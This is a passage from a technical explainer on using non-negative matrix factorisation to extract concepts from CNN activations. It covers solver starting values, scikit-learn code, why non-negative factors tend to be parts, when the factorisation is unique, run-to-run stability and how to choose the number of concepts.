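These results concern the worst case, in which k may grow with the matrix. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give an algorithm for exact and approximate NMF that runs in polynomial time for every fixed k. The best approximation can still be hard to find when k is small. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) shows, as its title states, that the problem is strongly NP-hard even with two concepts. A matrix of rank 2 always has an exact non-negative factorisation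 with two concepts, so the difficulty must lie in approximating matrices of higher rank, which include activation matrices. A solver can still find a good factorisation of a particular V, but it cannot certify that no better one exists.

### Starting values and stopping

The solver's result can depend on its starting values. If every entry of S and P starts at 1 in the five-position example, the first multiplicative update of S reaches the halfway point described above, with an error of 20, and every later update multiplies by 1. The two concepts never separate because they start identical and receive identical updates. Random starting values avoid this problem.

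Zeros are another trap, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. If the position (6, 5, 4) starts with scores of (1, 0), the second score stays at 0 and the first settles at 3.4, which leaves an error of 19.2, although scores of (3, 2) would bring it to 0. Lee and Seung write that repeating their updates is guaranteed to reach a locally optimal factorisation, but both traps show that this claim is too strong. Their proof establishes only that the error never rises.

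Many programs start from *non-negative double singular value decomposition* (NNDSVD), which builds non-negative starting values from the SVD. For the five-position matrix, the directions of the SVD are proportional to (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The second has mixed signs, so NNDSVD keeps only its positive or negative part, giving (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1). This start is sensible for coordinate descent, which can raise a zero. The multiplicative rule leaves zeros at zero, so it could never turn (1, 0, 0) into either of the correct directions. scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition.nmf* includes a warning that using NNDSVD with the multiplicative rule gives poorer results, and recommends two variants that fill in the zeros. One of them, "nndsvda", fills them with the average of V and is the library's default when k is no larger than either dimension of V.

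According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *NMF*, the solver stops after 200 iterations or when it meets a tolerance of 0.0001. Coordinate descent applies the tolerance to how far the entries are from meeting the conditions for a minimum, relative to the first sweep. The multiplicative rule applies it to the recent fall in error, relative to the starting error. A flat error only means that the solver has stopped making progress, as it had at 20 in the example. One precaution that takes little computation is to run several random starts and keep the factorisation with the lowest error. If a run reaches the iteration limit, one should raise the limit before interpreting the concepts.

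### The procedure in code and its cost

In this listing, `acts` is a NumPy array of one layer's activations after its ReLU, with the axes in PyTorch's order, and `new_acts` is the same kind of array for photographs outside the set.

```python
from sklearn.decomposition import NMF

def flatten(a):                        # (n, c, h, w) -> (n*h*w, c)
    return a.transpose(0, 2, 3, 1).reshape(-1, a.shape[1])

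n, c, h, w = acts.shape
k = 10
V = flatten(acts)

model = NMF(n_components=k, init="nndsvda", solver="cd",
            tol=1e-4, max_iter=500, random_state=0)
S = model.fit_transform(V)             # concept scores
P = model.components_                  # concept directions, as rows
U = V - S @ P                          # residual

unexplained = (U ** 2).sum() / (V ** 2).sum()
heat_maps = S.reshape(n, h, w, k)

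S_new = model.transform(flatten(new_acts))   # P stays fixed
```

In scikit-learn, the scores are called W and the directions H. Its optional penalties on large entries are zero by default, so the objective is half the squared error. `n_components` should always be set, because the default is one component per channel. Lucid, the library used in the tutorials for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, wraps the same scikit-learn functions in a helper called ChannelReducer.

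Computing time is rarely an obstacle. In 2018 Collins and colleagues could already factorise the activations of more than 6,000 images at once with five concepts, in less than a millisecond per image on a Titan X graphics card. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* gives current figures for one class, using ResNet-34, 25 concepts and an RTX A4500 card:

| Method | Time to fit one class | Peak graphics memory |
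| --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT | 0.50 s | 783 MB |
| FACE | 2.60 s | 795 MB |
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.03 s | 745 MB |

At these speeds, fitting all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about eight minutes with CRAFT and 43 with FACE. FACE is slower because it also compares the classifier's predictions. CRAFT uses one row per crop, so a matrix with one row per position would have many more rows and take longer to factorise.

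*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition, which is the fastest method because it fixes the scores in advance and solves only for the directions, a convex problem. It gets the scores by comparing image regions with phrases from a language model. This takes about 21 seconds per class, or six hours for all of ImageNet, but the user has to do it only once.

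Memory becomes a problem before time does. At four bytes per number, V for the 300 dog photographs takes up about 120 MB at the last block of ResNet-50 and 963 MB at the first. For larger matrices, scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.MiniBatchNMF* processes the rows in batches of 1,024 by default.

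## Why non-negative factors tend to be parts

The constraints S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0 make the problem harder to solve, and for the same number of concepts, the error can never be lower than that of the SVD. Researchers accept the loss of accuracy because non-negative directions are often easier to recognise. The usual explanation is that non-negative terms cannot cancel one another. This explains the zeros in the directions well, but it explains less well why a direction should match an ear or a wheel.

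### The no-cancellation argument

After a ReLU, every activation is zero or positive. If the scores and directions are too, the reconstruction of a position is a sum of non-negative terms, and no single term can exceed the total. For concept i and channel j, with u as the position's residual,

sᵢpᵢⱼ ≤ (sP)ⱼ = vⱼ − uⱼ

In an exact factorisation u is zero, so a concept cannot contribute more to a channel than the channel's activation. Where the activation is 0, every concept with a positive score must have a weight of 0 in that channel. For example, the direction (1, 1, 1) cannot have a positive score at the position (2, 1, 0), although it suits a position such as (2, 2, 2).

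A direction can therefore contain only channels that are active wherever it is used. An "ear" direction that included grass channels would add grass to every ear photographed indoors, and no other direction could subtract it. Separate directions for ears and grass work better, because they can be added together where both occur. The directions then tend to be *sparse*, with many zeros, and each describes a piece of what is present.

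The tendency of non-negative factors to be parts can be partly proved. Gillis (2012), in *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing*, notes that if a position has zero activation in one channel but some activation in another, then in an exact factorisation at least one direction must be zero in the first channel.

Real factorisations are approximate, so the rule doesn't hold strictly. In the previous section, the best reconstruction of the position (0, 3, 0) was (1, 1, 1), with both concepts adding to channels where the activation was 0. This gave a smaller total error than leaving the middle channel at zero.

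Zeros are still common, and Gillis and Glineur (2009), in *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explain why using the conditions for a minimum. Some entries would be negative without the constraint, which stops them at exactly zero, as it did with the second score of the position (4, 1, 0). They claim only that solutions "typically" have such zeros, so for approximate factorisations this is a tendency, not a theorem.

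### The experiment on faces

A year before their paper on algorithms, Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, compared three methods on 2,429 greyscale photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. In the layout used here, each row of the matrix is a whole face and each column is a pixel, so a direction is itself a small picture. All three methods had 49 directions and differed in their constraints:

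| Method | Constraint | What the 49 pictures showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector quantisation | Each face uses exactly one picture | Typical whole faces |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Pictures are perpendicular to one another; any sign allowed | Distorted whole faces, many without an obvious meaning |
| NMF | No negative values | Mouths, noses and other parts, in several versions |

Vector quantisation, a form of clustering, has to produce whole faces because it represents each photograph with a single picture. PCA, which is closely related to the SVD, can put almost anything into a picture because other pictures can cancel it out. With NMF, each face used only some of the parts.

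Lee and Seung also factorised word counts from encyclopedia articles, using 200 directions. The word "lead" had a large weight in two of them, once with "metal" and "copper" and once with "rules" and "law". The other words in each direction separate the two meanings, just as other channels can separate the clocks from the cauliflower in channel 1660.

The face experiment used one set of well-aligned photographs and relied on judgement by eye to identify parts. Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity was enough to produce parts, and they warned that success on faces did not imply success on objects seen from very different viewpoints or objects with many moving joints. Both conditions apply to ordinary photographs of dogs.

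### The five positions with and without signs

The SVD obtains its directions from the matrix VᵀV, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active together. For the five-position example from the previous section it is

24 14 4

14 14 14

4 14 24

Its eigenvalues are 42, 20 and 0, and the first two belong to the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). These two directions reproduce V exactly, because 42 + 20 = 62, the sum of all squared activations. The non-negative directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) also reproduce V exactly.

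| Activations | SVD score on (1, 1, 1) | SVD score on (1, 0, −1) | NMF score on (2, 1, 0) | NMF score on (0, 1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 4) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both factorisations have zero reconstruction error, so that measure cannot be used to choose between them, but their heat maps would look very different. The map for (1, 1, 1) is bright everywhere, since this direction mixes all three channels. The direction (1, 0, −1) contrasts the outer channels. Its score at the last position is 0, the same as at an empty position, although the last position contains both NMF concepts. The zero activation in the first row is the result of 1 − 1, a cancellation that NMF rules out.

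The sign constraint has no such effect when k = 1. Gillis and Glineur point out that the best single direction for non-negative data can always be non-negative, so the SVD already gives the NMF solution. In the example, that direction is (1, 1, 1), with an error of 20. Preventing cancellation favours parts only when there are at least two directions to divide the channels between.

NMF has to fit all its directions together. It cannot find them one at a time by subtracting the best single direction and factorising what remains, because the remainder can contain negative values, which NMF cannot use. For example, subtracting (1, 1, 1) from (2, 1, 0) leaves (1, 0, −1). Zhang and colleagues observe that NMF finds a new set of directions whenever k increases, while PCA keeps the old ones and adds another.

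### A cone around the data

There is a geometric way to see the same thing. Treat each position as a point in a space with one axis per channel. Since activations are non-negative, all the points lie in the corner of that space where no coordinate is below zero. The points that a set of directions can reconstruct exactly, using non-negative scores, form a cone with its tip at the origin. An exact factorisation is a cone that encloses all the data and still fits inside the corner:

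data ⊆ cone of the directions ⊆ non-negative corner

Donoho and Stodden set out this picture in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, and *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization through Cone Collapse* (2025) still uses it. The cone has to enclose the data, so its edges tend to lie near positions that contain mostly one thing. The leading direction of the SVD instead runs through the middle of the data, where everything is mixed.

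Dividing each row by its sum lets us draw the five positions on paper. They fall on three points along a straight line, with (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0, 0.33, 0.67) at the ends and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) halfway between. Each end point contains a zero, so it lies on the boundary of the corner. Moving a direction inwards would leave some data outside the cone, and moving it outwards along the line would make a weight negative, so the directions must be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

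Adding 1 to every activation changes the rows to (3, 2, 1), (5, 3, 1), (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 5) and (3, 3, 3), none of which contains a zero. The old directions still fit exactly, but so do (5, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 5), which mix all three channels. The same constraint no longer forces the directions to be sparse. Donoho and Stodden make the general point that many different cones can contain strictly positive data.

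The no-cancellation argument depends on zeros in the data as well as on non-negativity. A ReLU produces these zeros, but averaging over an image crop, as CRAFT does, removes many of them, because the average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position in the crop. The argument should therefore be weaker for crops than for single positions.

Zhang and colleagues draw a two-dimensional example with "mouth" on one axis and "eyes" on the other. Each dot is an instance with some amount of both. PCA measures from a point other than the origin, and one of its directions points towards negative values, which have no meaning in the drawing. Clustering draws an arrow from the origin to the centre of each cluster. These arrows are meaningful, but two clusters at different distances can have nearly the same direction, so clustering needs more directions than NMF to describe the data.

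They offer the drawing as a possible explanation of their results, including a test in which people recognised NMF concepts more reliably than PCA concepts. The argument is partly circular, because the drawing's axes are already the concepts that NMF is supposed to find. If every instance showed some mouth and some eyes, all the dots would lie well inside the corner, and directions that mixed mouth and eyes could enclose the dots just as well.

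### When the faces stay whole

Plain NMF does not always find parts, even in faces. Li, Hou and colleagues applied it to the ORL face collection in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (2001) and obtained pictures of whole faces. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004), Hoyer repeated both this experiment and Lee and Seung's, and again obtained whole faces from the ORL collection and parts from Lee and Seung's photographs.

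Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how well the images were aligned by hand. This is plausible because each column of the matrix is a fixed pixel. Pixels that always show the nose brighten and darken together, so they can form a part. If the nose moves by a few pixels between photographs, the same pixel can show nose in one and cheek in another.

Donoho and Stodden found a different kind of failure in a set of 256 stick figures. Each figure has a torso and four limbs, and each limb takes one of four positions. They had proved that NMF recovers the true parts under strict conditions on the images. These figures meet the conditions except that the torso never changes. NMF separated all 16 combinations of limb and position, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them.

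The no-cancellation argument allows a limb direction to include some of the torso, because the torso is present wherever a limb is and so is never added to a picture that lacks it. Four limb directions that each contain a quarter of the torso add up to exactly one torso. In a CNN, the ear, muzzle and leg directions could likewise include channels that are active all over a dog.

Too few directions also cause mixing. When Gillis and Glineur factorised the stick figures with only eight directions, NMF combined several limbs into one direction, though the directions were still fairly sparse.

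### Asking for sparser factors

Hoyer's remedy is to let the user set how sparse the factors should be. For a vector x with n entries, he defines

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xⱼ| / √Σxⱼ²) / (√n − 1)

This is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equal. The direction (2, 1, 0) has a sparseness of 0.53, and (5, 3, 1) has 0.29 even though it contains no zeros. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) notes that the formula arguably measures skewness more than sparsity, but uses it because rescaling a vector does not change its value.

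The user can fix the sparseness of the directions, of each concept's scores across the data, or of both. After every gradient step, the algorithm replaces each constrained vector with the closest non-negative vector that has the required sparseness. When the sparseness of the directions was set high enough, the algorithm separated the ORL faces into parts, and the exact value made little difference.

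The sparseness constraint can also prevent NMF from finding parts. On Lee and Seung's faces, a sparseness of 0.8 for the directions gave parts much like those from plain NMF, but 0.2 gave whole faces. A sparseness of 0.8 for the scores instead also gave whole faces, because each direction was then used for fewer photographs and had to represent more of each one. Sparse scores did help with small patches of natural scenes. Plain NMF gave round blobs, while a sparseness of 0.85 for the scores gave oriented edges and lines, which many researchers consider the best basic features for such images. The parts found with these constraints therefore partly reflect an assumption about what should be sparse.

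Gillis and Glineur instead require SP ≤ V in every entry. Where an activation is zero, each concept must then have either a zero score at that position or a zero weight in that channel, even when the factorisation is approximate. With eight directions on the stick figures, this constraint gave one body part per direction, whereas plain NMF had mixed body parts together.

In 2012, Gillis proposed a method that makes the data sparser before the factorisation. It subtracts multiples of some data points from others while keeping every entry non-negative. In the shifted example, subtracting a fifth of (1, 3, 5) from (5, 3, 1) leaves (4.8, 2.4, 0), which is proportional to (2, 1, 0). This recovers the sparse direction, but we can't tell from the shifted data that it is the right one.

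### From pixels to channels

In the face matrix, a zero weight removes a pixel, so a sparse direction is a small region of the picture. Zero weights in V remove channels instead, so a sparse direction there is a small group of channels. These channels may be active over any area of the image, so the direction need not correspond to a part of the object. A compact heat map comes from zeros in the scores.

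Non-negative factors do not always correspond to parts, and what they represent can depend on how many are used. When Collins and colleagues factorised photographs of a gymnast, a single factor gave a heat map covering most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam she was standing on.

NMF needs less careful alignment with CNN activations than it did with the faces, because a leg can move around the photograph, and even bend, and still produce similar channel values. However, the contributions of different features to a channel do not always add. Suppose an ear contributes 2 to a channel's input and grass contributes −3. After the ReLU, the ear alone gives 2, grass alone gives 0, and both together give 0. An ear direction that includes this channel will overestimate the channel's value where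 an ear appears with grass, and NMF has no negative weights to correct the error.

For CNN layers, the claim that non-negativity produces better concepts is based on experience. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues write that the groups from NMF "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than those without the constraint, but they give no measurement. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with PCA is stronger evidence because it tested whether people could recognise the concepts. But PCA also requires perpendicular directions and subtracts an average, so the test does not isolate the effect of the sign constraint.

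### Evidence against a class

The constraints prevent cancellation only in the reconstruction, since the network head can still have negative weights. After the last block of ResNet-50, the head multiplies the averaged activations by a list W of class weights. Zhang and colleagues show that each concept's weight for the class is then an entry of PW, which can be positive or negative.

If the class weights are (1, −1, −0.5), then of the two directions from the first section, ear (2, 1, 0) has a weight of 2 − 1 = 1 and grass (0, 1, 3) has a weight of −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. With average scores of 1 for ear and 0.4 for grass, their contributions to the class score are 1 and −1, so grass cancels out the ear. Both heat maps would still be bright where their concepts occur, and neither would show that grass counts against the class. Finding that out requires multiplying the directions by the head's weights.

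## When different answers fit equally well

Two people who factorise the same activation matrix with the same number of concepts can end up with different heat maps. They may have the same concepts in a different order or on a different scale, which is harmless. The matrix may have several exact factorisations, which all fit the data equally well. Or the two runs may have stopped at different minima because they started from different values.

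### Order and scale

Reordering or rescaling the concepts doesn't change SP. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) therefore counts a factorisation as identifiable if its solutions differ only in order and scale. To fix the scale, one divides each direction by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and multiplies its scores by that length. For example, (2, 1, 0) has a length of about 2.24, so a score of 1 becomes 2.24. Each score then equals the length of the vector that the concept adds to the activations, so it is fair to show the heat maps of different concepts on one colour scale.

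### Three positions with many exact answers

Suppose a layer has three channels and V has the rows (3, 2, 1), (1, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 4). The directions (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) fit it exactly, because the third row is the sum of the other two. The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) also fit it exactly:

| Activations | Scores on (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) | Scores on (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
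| (3, 2, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

The top position contains a single concept with one pair, but both concepts, in a ratio of three to one, with the other. There are infinitely many more answers, because one direction can lie anywhere between (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) and the other anywhere between (1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 2).

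Feeding SP to the network head can't show which pair is right, because SP is the same for every pair. But the choice of pair changes how much each concept appears to contribute to the class score. With the class weights (1, −1, −0.5) from the previous section, the top position contributes 0.5 to the score, before any averaging over positions. Under the pair (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), all of this comes from one concept. Under the pair (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), one concept contributes 1.5 and the other −1, so a researcher would report evidence against the class at this position that they would not find with the first pair.

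An added preference can decide between factorisations that fit equally well. Gillis's preprocessing favours sparse directions, which on this matrix leads to (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies minimum-volume NMF, a variant that favours the narrowest cone around the data and so leads to (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3). The data give no reason to choose one preference over the other.

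### Why the five-position matrix has only one answer

The matrix used earlier, with rows (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 2), does not have this problem. The cone around it allowed only the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). This is because position 1 is active in channel 1 and zero in channel 3, while position 3 is the reverse, so each needs a direction that cannot appear at the other. With k = 2 there are no other directions, so each of these two positions contains a single concept.

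*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) gives the general version. It applies when k concepts fit a matrix exactly and we can assign each concept its own position and channel, so that each assigned position is active in its concept's channel and zero in the channels assigned to the other concepts. The factorisation is then unique up to order and scale, and we can read it off without a solver. For the first concept, we can use position 1 and channel 1, where the activation is 2. The direction is row 1, (2, 1, 0). The scores are channel 1's values over the five positions, (2, 4, 0, 0, 2), divided by 2, which gives (1, 2, 0, 0, 1).

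The three-position matrix has no zeros and fails this test. Each of its two answers in the table meets half of the requirement. With (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), each concept has a position to itself, but both use every channel. With (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), each concept has a channel to itself, but both are present at every position. In the five-position matrix, each concept has both a position and a channel to itself.

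### Separability and Donoho and Stodden's conditions

Researchers call a factorisation *separable* if every concept has at least one position where no other concept is present. The idea came from hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths per pixel, and where the assumption is that each material completely fills at least one pixel. The same definition applies to text, with words in place of positions. *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) gives the example of an "anchor" word that appears in only one topic.

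In a separable factorisation, each direction is a row of V up to scale, so the task is to find which rows. Arora and colleagues showed that this takes polynomial time even when k grows with the matrix, so assuming separability avoids the worst-case hardness of general NMF. Separability does not guarantee a unique answer, however. On the three-position matrix, their method would return (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), but if positions and channels swapped roles, it would return (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Gillis notes that every non-negative matrix of rank 2 is separable, so with two concepts the assumption excludes none of these matrices.

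Donoho and Stodden proved uniqueness for collections of images built from parts, where each part comes in several versions, such as a limb in several positions. They require three things:

- every image is a sum of parts with non-negative weights;
- each version of each part has a pixel that nothing else uses;
- the collection contains every combination of versions, a condition that *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) calls complete factorial sampling.

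In the stick figures, each version of a limb is missing from three quarters of the images, and the resulting zeros keep the limbs separate. The torso, which leaked into the other parts, appears in every image.

Real feature maps fit these conditions poorly. Channels take the place of pixels, and many channels respond to several things, as channel 1660 does to clocks and cauliflower. Photographs of dogs also do not contain every combination of parts, since a muzzle nearly always comes with a head. It is just as hard to find a position that contains only one concept at the end of ResNet-50, where one position can depend on the whole photograph. A picture of nothing but lawn could provide such a position for grass, but no ordinary picture does so for an ear. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* also describes separability as "easily violated in practice".

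However, none of these sufficient conditions is necessary. Later work replaced separability with the *sufficiently scattered condition*, which only requires the scores to be spread widely enough, with many positions where one concept or another is absent. Under this condition, no concept needs a position to itself.

Collins and colleagues argue that the "true zeros" from a ReLU make CNN layers favourable for NMF. Each zero restricts which concepts can be present at a position, so more zeros in V leave fewer possible answers and make the problem less ill-posed. This is a good reason to read a layer directly after its ReLU, but the zeros also have to fall where they separate one concept from another. For example, adding a channel that is always zero to the three-position matrix makes a quarter of its entries zero, but both pairs of directions still fit.

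After a fit, one can check whether each concept has a position where only it has a non-zero score and a channel where only it has a non-zero weight. If so, no other non-negative S and P give the same product SP, but a different product might have an equally small error.

### Different starts, different minima

With real activations, the fit is approximate, and the result can also depend on the starting values. For example, if the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and we ask for two concepts, leaving out any one row gives an error of 1. Merging the first two into the direction (1, 1, 0) and keeping the third gives the same error, and no two directions, even with negative entries, give a lower one. The starting values determine which concept disappears. Keeping the run with the lowest error, as recommended earlier, removes runs that stopped at a worse minimum but does not break such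 a tie.

Comparing the reconstructions, SP, from two runs helps tell the causes apart. If SP is nearly the same but the directions differ, the data do not determine the directions, and more restarts will not fix that. More varied images might, particularly images that lack some of the concepts. If SP differs, the solver has found different approximations.

### A stability test

A researcher who cannot prove uniqueness can still check which directions come back. One refits with new starting values, then with new subsets of the photographs, and matches the directions of each new run to those of a reference run. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, define stability as the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching:

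stability(P, P′) = max over π of (1/k) Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, p′_π(i))

where π is an assignment of the directions of one run to those of the other. Matching each direction to its nearest neighbour instead could use the same partner twice. Suppose direction 1 has cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with two candidates, and direction 2 has 0.93 and 0.60 with the same two. Both are closest to the first candidate. The best assignment gives that candidate to direction 2 and the other to direction 1, with an average of 0.915.

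The listing below continues the earlier code. SciPy's `linear_sum_assignment` finds the best matching.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def fit(V, k, seed):
    model = NMF(n_components=k, init="random", max_iter=2000,
                random_state=seed).fit(V)
    P = model.components_
    return P / np.linalg.norm(P, axis=1, keepdims=True)

def matched_cosines(P, Q):             # one value per row of P
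    C = P @ Q.T
    i, j = linear_sum_assignment(C, maximize=True)
    return C[i, j]

P = fit(V, k, seed=0)                  # reference run
starts = [matched_cosines(P, fit(V, k, s)) for s in range(1, 11)]

maps = V.reshape(n, h * w, c)          # keep each photograph whole
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
subsets = []
for s in range(1, 11):
    keep = rng.choice(n, size=n // 2, replace=False)
    subsets.append(matched_cosines(P, fit(maps[keep].reshape(-1, c), k, s)))
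```

Each subset contains whole photographs because neighbouring positions overlap, so splitting a photograph between two subsets would make the subsets too alike. One then keeps the directions that recur, for instance those with a matched cosine above 0.9 in at least nine runs out of ten, though there is no standard cut-off. The values for each direction are more useful than their average, because with ten concepts an average of 0.86 could mean nine directions at 0.93 and one at 0.23.

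The runs have to start from different places. In scikit-learn, the default start comes from the SVD of V, and changing `random_state` barely alters it, so the listing sets `init="random"`. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows how much a shared start can matter for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. On rabbit photographs, giving both runs of an ordinary autoencoder the same starting directions cut the average cosine distance between matched directions from 0.433 to 0.068.

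*CPG-PAD*, the biometric method mentioned earlier, has a similar limitation. It reports an average similarity of 84.4% across all 15 of its concepts, against 5.5% for a random baseline. It uses semi-NMF, which allows negative weights in the directions, with a deterministic start, and the paper notes that its random seeds add no variation. The 84.4% therefore measures agreement between settings of the method, not between different starts.

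Cosines between non-negative vectors also tend to be high, even when the vectors point in different directions. The cosine between (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) is 0.71. Between (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which belong to rival answers for the three-position matrix, it is 0.96, so they would count as the same concept under a cut-off of 0.9. Brzozowski and Chung recommend subtracting the mean from the activations before fitting, but that creates negative values, which NMF cannot use. An alternative is to compare the matched cosines with those between different directions in the same run. If those are already around 0.7, a match of 0.9 is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it appears.

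### How much the results vary in practice

Collins and colleagues repeated their factorisations of VGG-19 activations with different starting values and plotted the spread in overlap with hand-outlined parts. The differences in overlap between convolutional blocks were still clear. However, two runs can have the same average overlap while finding different parts, so the experiment tests how good the maps are more than whether the directions agree between runs.

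In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues report low variance between runs but warn that their solver has no formal guarantee of finding a unique solution. They give no figure for this variance, and the experiments they refer to measure how the network's output changes as concepts are removed or added, not how closely the concept directions match between runs. The runs may also have started close together, because the solver starts from scikit-learn's solution, which itself starts from an SVD.

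*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct measurement. They ran NMF on the last layer of three CNNs for ten ImageNet classes, using different subsets of 1,000 images, and matched the directions across subsets with an optimal assignment. The scores were 0.14 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for MobileNetV2 and 0.17 for EfficientNetV2, where lower is better. If the score is one minus the cosine, as the lower-is-better scale suggests, matched directions had an average cosine of about 0.85. Most of what NMF finds in these layers therefore seems to stay similar when the images change, but the averages do not show how many individual concepts were lost, and the results include no chance level for comparison.

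Newer figures are for variants of plain NMF. Fel, Lubana and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision network whose activations can be negative. They changed only the random seed over four runs and obtained 0.925 for semi-NMF and 0.933 for convex NMF, which builds its directions from data points.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 networks, 99 of them convolutional. For each network, they factorised a table of similarities between 22,248 images instead of the activations, using 50 dimensions and five random starts. The median agreement between runs on the same network was 0.84, on a score that uses squared cosines and is corrected so that 0 means chance. This median is slightly inflated because they had tuned the similarity measure partly for stability.

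The same study gives some support for keeping directions that recur, though it measured recurrence across networks rather than across runs. Human raters could make no sense of 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. But recurrence had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much a dimension contributed to the reconstruction, so dropping unstable directions can discard a large part of what the layer represents. After dropping any, one should recompute the scores using only the remaining directions and report the new residual.

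## Choosing the number of concepts

The user must set k, the number of concepts, before the solver starts, and the choice affects every concept. NMF merges things a person would keep apart if k is too small, and splits a concept into pieces or returns near copies of it if k is too large. The best value also depends on the purpose, since a short list is easier to read but a long one reproduces the network's output more closely.

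### What changes as k grows

The five-position matrix used earlier shows both problems. With one concept, the factorisation merges (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) into (1, 1, 1) and leaves an error of 20, while with two concepts it fits the matrix exactly.

A third direction cannot improve this fit, so the data do not determine it. It could be a second copy of (2, 1, 0), with the scores split arbitrarily between the copies. It could be (1, 1, 1), which would treat the position containing both concepts as a separate concept. The solver could also return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are the three channels, and S would then equal V. This solution exists whenever k is at least the number of channels, so a factorisation with a large k can fit perfectly without finding any concepts.

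Increasing k changes all the NMF directions, whereas PCA keeps its existing directions and adds new ones. The concepts from a five-concept NMF fit are therefore not a subset of those from a ten-concept fit, and a name given to a heat map at k = 5 needs checking again at k = 10.

The gymnast photographs that Collins and colleagues factorised show the same behaviour in VGG-19. They gave a concept the label of every hand-outlined part that it covered by more than half, then measured its overlap with those parts taken together:

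| k | Parts covered by each concept, with overlap |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Whole body 43% |
| 2 | Torso and waist 35%; arms, legs and head 20% |
| 3 | Torso and waist 38%; arms and head 22%; legs 33% |
| 4 | Torso and waist 40%; torso, arms and head 33%; legs 37%; background 14% |

At k = 2, the arms, legs and head share a concept that fits them poorly. At k = 3, the legs get their own concept, which raises their overlap to 33%. At k = 4, the fourth concept locates the beam, but the overlaps of the other three also change because NMF fits all four together. Different starting values may explain some of that change.

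Collins and colleagues interpret the concepts found at successive values of k as a hierarchy of parts and sub-parts, but the method does not require the concepts at one k to divide neatly into those at the next. At k = 4, the torso falls under two different concepts.

A single concept works well only if the object dominates the photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, one concept located cats correctly in 79% of pictures but chairs in only 4%. A cat often fills much of the picture, while a chair usually appears among tables, people and the rest of a room.

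### Why three to five concepts scored best

Collins and colleagues also measured the overlap between each concept and its best-matching body part or building part, then averaged it over all the concepts. The best k was between 3 and 5, depending on the layer and the images. This range is a useful starting point for finding the main parts of an object, but weak evidence about how many concepts a layer contains.

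One reason is that the annotators outlined parts only to a certain level of detail. If NMF separates a leg into ankle and thigh but the annotators outlined only "leg", both concepts get a low score even when the division is accurate. The same happened with the motorbike concepts that separated the top of a wheel from the bottom. For cats, two of the three concepts at k = 3 matched the head, and at k = 4 three of the four matched parts of the head and neck. The labels alone are not enough to tell a finer division of the head from near copies of one concept, so one has to look at the heat maps.

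The measure also tends to give small parts lower scores, because the region kept from each concept's heat maps covers about a quarter of the pixels across the set, whatever the value of k. One aeroplane concept consistently highlighted the wheels but had a low overlap, which Collins and colleagues attributed to the coarse heat maps.

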